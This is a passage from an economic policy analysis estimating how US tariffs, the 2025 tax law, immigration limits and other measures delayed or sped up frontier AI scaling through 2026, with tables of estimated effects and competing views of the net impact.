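| Largest training runs | 5-fold | 9 days | 33 days |

The lowest growth rate is the most cautious choice because it gives the longest delays, about 75% longer than with fivefold growth. It is also the easiest to justify over several years, because training runs can grow faster than the chip supply only if developers give each run a larger share of the chips, and that share can't rise forever.

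A tariff that stays at the same rate delays each model by the same amount of time. If a 4% cost increase makes a 2026 model half a month late, it also makes a 2028 model half a month late. The formula measures computing power rather than capability. If better methods tripled each chip's useful output every year, a lab would recover from a 4% cost increase in about a week.

### When the formula gives the wrong answer

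The formula understates the delay when a developer can't solve the problem with money. It gives a delay of less than three hours for a $750,000 duty on a large transformer at a $2.9 billion site, but the site can't open without the transformer. If a site with 10% of a developer's planned computing power opens three months late, the developer is about six weeks behind its plan until the site opens.

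Delays like this are common. In June 2026, CCIA cited a Bloomberg report that almost half of the US data centers planned for that year faced delays because of strained infrastructure supplies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Neither account attributes the delays to tariffs.

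The formula overstates the delay when buyers respond to higher prices by spending more, as Microsoft did during the memory shortage of 2026. In April, Microsoft planned to spend $190 billion that year, including about $25 billion to cover higher prices for memory and other components, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Its budget had grown to cover a cost increase of about 15%, almost as much as CCIA expects from a broad chip tariff. The plan later fell to $175 billion, but CFO Dive reported that an accounting change caused the drop.

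Amazon did the same in July, raising its 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion because of memory costs. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said even this would not provide enough capacity to meet demand, according to Fortune (2026). A company that can sell all the capacity it builds has little reason to build less when its costs rise by 10%.

A tariff might be more disruptive than the rise in memory prices. Memory became more expensive for everyone, so companies could not avoid the increase by building abroad, but a US tariff would make foreign sites cheaper by comparison. The companies also have less cash to spare. By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier. If their data center costs rose by 15.6%, the increase on $720 billion of spending could reach $112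 billion, and they would have to borrow much of it.

Chip supply also limits the effect of prices. Advanced packaging, which joins chips to their memory, and the memory itself limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. When factories can't make more chips, a US tariff mainly affects who gets them. A US tax break may likewise help American companies outbid foreign ones, or it may let Nvidia charge more, so the formula can overstate the tax law's benefit as well.

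### The measures on one scale

American Action Forum found that tariffs on imports of chips and related components averaged only about 0.7% between January and October 2025. Even if a developer paid that rate on the whole cost of a data center, the delay would be under three days. The duties on metals and power equipment probably added 1.7% to 2.6% to that cost, which comes to a delay of 7 to 10 days.

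An early industry estimate was similar. In *Tariff Armageddon?*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) expected tariffs to raise data center construction costs by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage. But they expected the total cost of owning and running AI servers to rise by less than 2%, equivalent to a delay of at most eight days, because they had found that companies could import servers through Mexico tariff-free. They wrote in April 2025, a day before President Trump exempted computers, and could not have accounted for the later 50% metal tariffs.

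The range for the tax law comes from estimates of how ordinary businesses respond to cheaper equipment. If the law led AI companies to buy 0.8% to 2.3% more equipment, it sped up scaling by 3 to 9 days.

| Measure | Direction | Rough size | Earliest effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs on servers and chips, after exemptions | Slower | 0–3 days | 2025 | Good |
| Tariffs on metals and power equipment | Slower | 7–10 days | 2025 | Fair; import shares are assumptions |
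| Threat of a broad chip tariff | Unclear | No estimate | 2025 | Weak |
| Broad 25% chip tariff without a data center exemption (not in force) | Slower | About 2 months | 2027 | Fair for costs, weak for companies' response |
| Wind and solar restrictions | Slower | No estimate | About 2028 | Fair for lost electricity, weak for AI |
| $100,000 H-1B fee | Slower | No estimate, but small at the richest labs | Late 2025 | Fair |
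| Student visa limits and travel bans | Slower | No estimate | 2027 | Good for enrollment, weak for labs |
| Immigration raids | Slower | No reported delay to an AI site | 2025 | Weak |
| Fewer science grants | Slower | No estimate | About 2030 | Good for grants, weak for labs |
| Immediate expensing | Faster | 3–9 days | 2025 | Fair; studies cover ordinary businesses |
| Larger credit for chip factories | Faster | No estimate | About 2029 | Fair |
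| Permits, federal land and grid connections | Faster | No estimate; months at a single site are possible | 2026 | Weak; no developer has named a case |
| Repeal of AI rules and challenges to state laws | Faster | Close to zero | 2025 | Fair |
| Looser chip export rules | Unclear | Close to zero at first | 2026 | Weak |
| Nuclear orders and Genesis Mission | Faster | No estimate | After 2026 | Weak |

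The range for the tax law could be too low for a company short of cash. A company that couldn't borrow and spent all its postponed tax on servers could have had 13% more of them in 2026, a gain of about seven weeks. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so the postponed tax was worth more to them than a year earlier. But they could still borrow easily, so their gain was probably much closer to nine days than to seven weeks.

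### Why lost researchers don't convert into months

The formula works for servers because they have a price and a lab can buy more of them next year. Nobody has a comparable figure for how long a model is delayed when a lab has 8% fewer researchers to choose from. The delay depends on which researchers are missing and how well the lab can replace them with other companies' staff or with AI.

A steady tariff puts a developer behind by a fixed amount, but a shortage of researchers could slow progress every year. If it made progress 2% slower, the labs would fall about one week further behind each year. After ten years they would be about ten weeks behind, a longer delay than CCIA's broad chip tariff would cause. The 2% is only an example, and the true figure could be close to zero if AI takes over most research.

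Lost electricity is hard to convert into model delays for another reason. Losing a solar farm planned for 2028 would delay a model only if the training site that would have used its power couldn't find another supply. The leading developers are the most likely to find one, since they can pay for gas turbines or move to another state. So the loss could fall mostly on smaller data centers and on households, through higher bills.

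### The result against each baseline

Compared with a continuation of 2024 policies, the tariffs delayed frontier AI scaling by 7 to 13 days, and the tax law sped it up by 3 to 9 days. The net effect of the measures with estimates is between a ten-day delay and a two-day gain. The measures without estimates could turn a net delay into a net gain, or the reverse. One site opening three months early because of a faster permit might be enough, as might a few key researchers taking jobs in London or Beijing.

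Compared with the second baseline, the 2025 program without its restrictive measures, the administration's policies delayed frontier scaling by one or two weeks by the end of 2026, plus the effect of any staff the labs lost. This estimate is more certain because nearly all the measures removed in this comparison slowed scaling. It would overstate the delay if the tariffs had greatly sped up construction of American chip factories, but those factories could not have added many AI chips by 2026.

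The exemption for computers only limited a new tariff, so it did not help AI under either baseline. It looks helpful only compared with a third possibility, in which the administration had imposed the April 2025 tariffs on everything. People can therefore disagree about whether the exemption helped AI because they are comparing it with different alternatives.

### Did tariffs on everything else help AI?

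Tariffs that exempt one industry could speed its growth by holding back the industries that compete with it for money and equipment. In autumn 2025, Politano argued in Apricitas that exempting data center computers had made aerospace factories much more expensive to build relative to data centers, because only the factories' equipment faced the tariffs. Kitchen cabinets faced a 50% tariff, while data center computers entered duty-free.

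The tariffs made factories more expensive relative to data centers, though probably only modestly. Suppose imported goods make up 40% of a factory's cost and 62% of a data center's, the latter being the share implied by CCIA's figures. At Waugh's average tariff rates of 12.1% for the factory's imports and 4.5% for the data center's, the tariffs add 4.8% to the factory's cost and 2.8% to the data center's, making the factory about 2% more expensive relative to the data center. The gap would be larger for a factory that imported a lot of heavily taxed machinery.

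This speeds up AI only if an investor drops the factory and the money, workers or power it would have used go to an AI developer. The investment figures seem to fit at first. Politano found that inflation-adjusted investment in structures fell in 2025 and investment in industrial equipment barely grew, while tariff-exempt electronics boomed. Horwich reports that imports of AI-related goods in January 2026 were 111% above their 2023 monthly average, while imports of the goods least relevant to AI were 14% below theirs.

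But the two groups of imports followed nearly identical trends only until early 2024, when they began to diverge, more than a year before the April 2025 tariffs. Factory construction also peaked in 2024, as companies finished projects they had started with federal subsidies. Some of the later drop in ordinary imports came from companies using up goods they had stockpiled before the tariffs.

It is also hard to see whose capital would have moved from canceled factories to data centers. Amazon was not choosing between a data center and an aircraft factory. Banks and pension funds can lend to either, so canceled factories could in principle have made loans cheaper for data center developers. But in April 2025, Patel and colleagues reported rising interest rates and tighter lending after the tariff announcement, which made capital more expensive for AI companies too.

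Electricians are the workers most likely to have moved from canceled factories to data centers, since both need them, but no one appears to have counted how many did. The evidence suggests that the cancellations did not free much power or equipment for AI. If they had freed much electricity, its price should have eased, but Politano found that US electricity prices had risen by more than 6% in a year. Spending on construction of power plants and power lines stayed near $150 billion a year, below its peak in late 2023. He attributed part of the problem to tariffs on transformers, batteries and switches, which data centers also had to pay.

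Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* describes data centers also competing with apartment buildings and office towers for cooling equipment, pushing up prices for everyone. AI companies seem to have taken resources from other buyers mostly by paying more, which they would have done without tariffs.

The relative-price effect may still have helped a little, especially with lenders. Even if the whole 2% had reached AI developers as lower costs, it would have been worth about eight days. That would cancel much of the direct cost of the tariffs, but the assumption is generous and has little evidence behind it. Politano's stronger claim, that the exemption clearly accelerated the AI boom, is right only in comparison with the full April tariffs.

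### How fast spending and chip supply grew

The buildout continued at great speed, whatever effect the policies had. The next table shows capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The 2025 figure comes from Tom's Hardware, the 2024 figure is calculated from percentages in Fitzgerald, and the rest come directly from Fitzgerald.

| Year | Capital spending by the four companies |
|---|---|
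| 2024 | About $250 billion |
| 2025 | About $410 billion |
| 2026 (company plans) | $720–740 billion |
| 2027 (Fitzgerald's expectation) | About $1 trillion |

*AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) gives a similar total for 2026. The companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. These totals are an imperfect measure of AI investment, because Amazon's cloud division accounted for only about two-thirds of the company's spending that quarter, and higher component prices explain at least $45 billion of Amazon's and Microsoft's plans for the year.

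Chip supply is a better measure of computing power. It has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new. Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown but could not distinguish them from chance, and a gap between two generations of Nvidia chips may explain them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) shows faster growth at particular companies, with Anthropic's spending on computing growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

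None of this growth shows that the administration's policies helped. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the computing power used to train the most notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010, under three presidents with very different trade and tax policies. Growth after a policy is evidence for the policy only if there is reason to think growth would otherwise have been slower.

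Critics can't blame the 2025 tariffs for the drop from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth in chip supply either, because the slowdown came in 2024, before President Trump returned to office. The figures are also too rough to show a small effect. A two-week delay means having about 3.5% less computing power than planned on any given date. The four companies' spending rose by 22% in a single quarter of 2026, so a 3.5% difference would be too small to tell apart from ordinary variation.

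### Four views of the net effect

The administration argues that it removed the most important obstacles. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan argued that environmental permitting and other rules made it almost impossible to build power plants and data centers fast enough, and the White House credited the tax law with starting a business boom. The administration could also point out that it exempted AI hardware from its tariffs when it mattered. CCIA, which opposes a broad chip tariff, agrees that the January 2026 exemption reflected an official judgment that taxing these inputs was not in the national interest.

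This case is strongest for developers that generate their own power, since they need air permits, and for companies that are short of cash. The lack of examples weakens it, since any developer that opened a site early because of a federal permit would have had strong reason to thank the president publicly. The companies had also announced most of their 2025 spending before the tax law passed.

Other writers think policy barely affected the AI industry. Lincicome and colleagues at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes tariffs, wrote in April 2026 that AI inputs were entering the country "almost entirely free of tariffs". They acknowledged that free trade was not the only cause of the boom. Waugh suggested that the AI boom may have done more to shape US trade in 2025 than the dramatic changes in trade policy did. The estimates in days support this view for computing power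 up to December 2026, but they are weak evidence about the supply of researchers. Even when the average tariff is low, one taxed or restricted part that arrives late can cause an expensive delay.

CSIS argued in August 2025 that the net effect would be negative, because tariffs already in force or announced would raise data center construction costs considerably even without a chip tariff. Patel and colleagues had worried more about money than about parts. They thought the economic uncertainty caused by the tariffs "could become the single largest barrier to American AI supremacy", and that in the worst case a global recession would force the labs to abandon training runs to save cash. Politano added that taxing power equipment while exempting computers would worsen the electricity shortage.

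The recession did not come, and lenders kept financing data centers on a huge scale. CSIS was right about construction costs, but construction is the smaller part of the total cost. The argument about electricity is more persuasive, because a developer can't train anything without power, even with plenty of cheap servers. So far the leading developers have mostly found power, though often by building their own gas plants. The negative view fits the second baseline well. It would fit the first only if losses of researchers were larger than anyone has found, or if someone could trace a delay at a major site to a tariff.

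The last view is that the administration helped AI scaling at first and will hurt it later. This view combines claims from different authors. The tax law gave companies cash sooner, while the effects of fewer students and grants will arrive around 2030. Phase two of the chip tariffs could begin before then. Long and Ostertag estimate that a 25% chip tariff would reduce US economic output by a cumulative $1.6 trillion. CSIS expects the country to rely on imported chips for the next five years of the buildout, so developers could not avoid the tariff by buying US-made chips.

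The size of that later loss depends heavily on the terms of phase two. CCIA estimates that a 10% tariff that still exempted servers would raise data center costs by only 1.9%, which would delay developers by about a week instead of two months. The administration has a strong reason to choose this milder version or keep the full exemption. Information-processing equipment and software accounted for about 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, according to an estimate by economist Jason Furman that CCIA cites.

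The first half of this view is uncertain because the early gain from the tax law was probably no larger than the early cost of the tariffs. The second half is more plausible because several of the slowing measures take years to have an effect, while the tax law's largest cash benefits come soon after each purchase. But Congress could restore research funding, courts have already blocked several of the visa measures, and American chip factories opening around 2029 would help in the same years when the missing doctoral students would have graduated.
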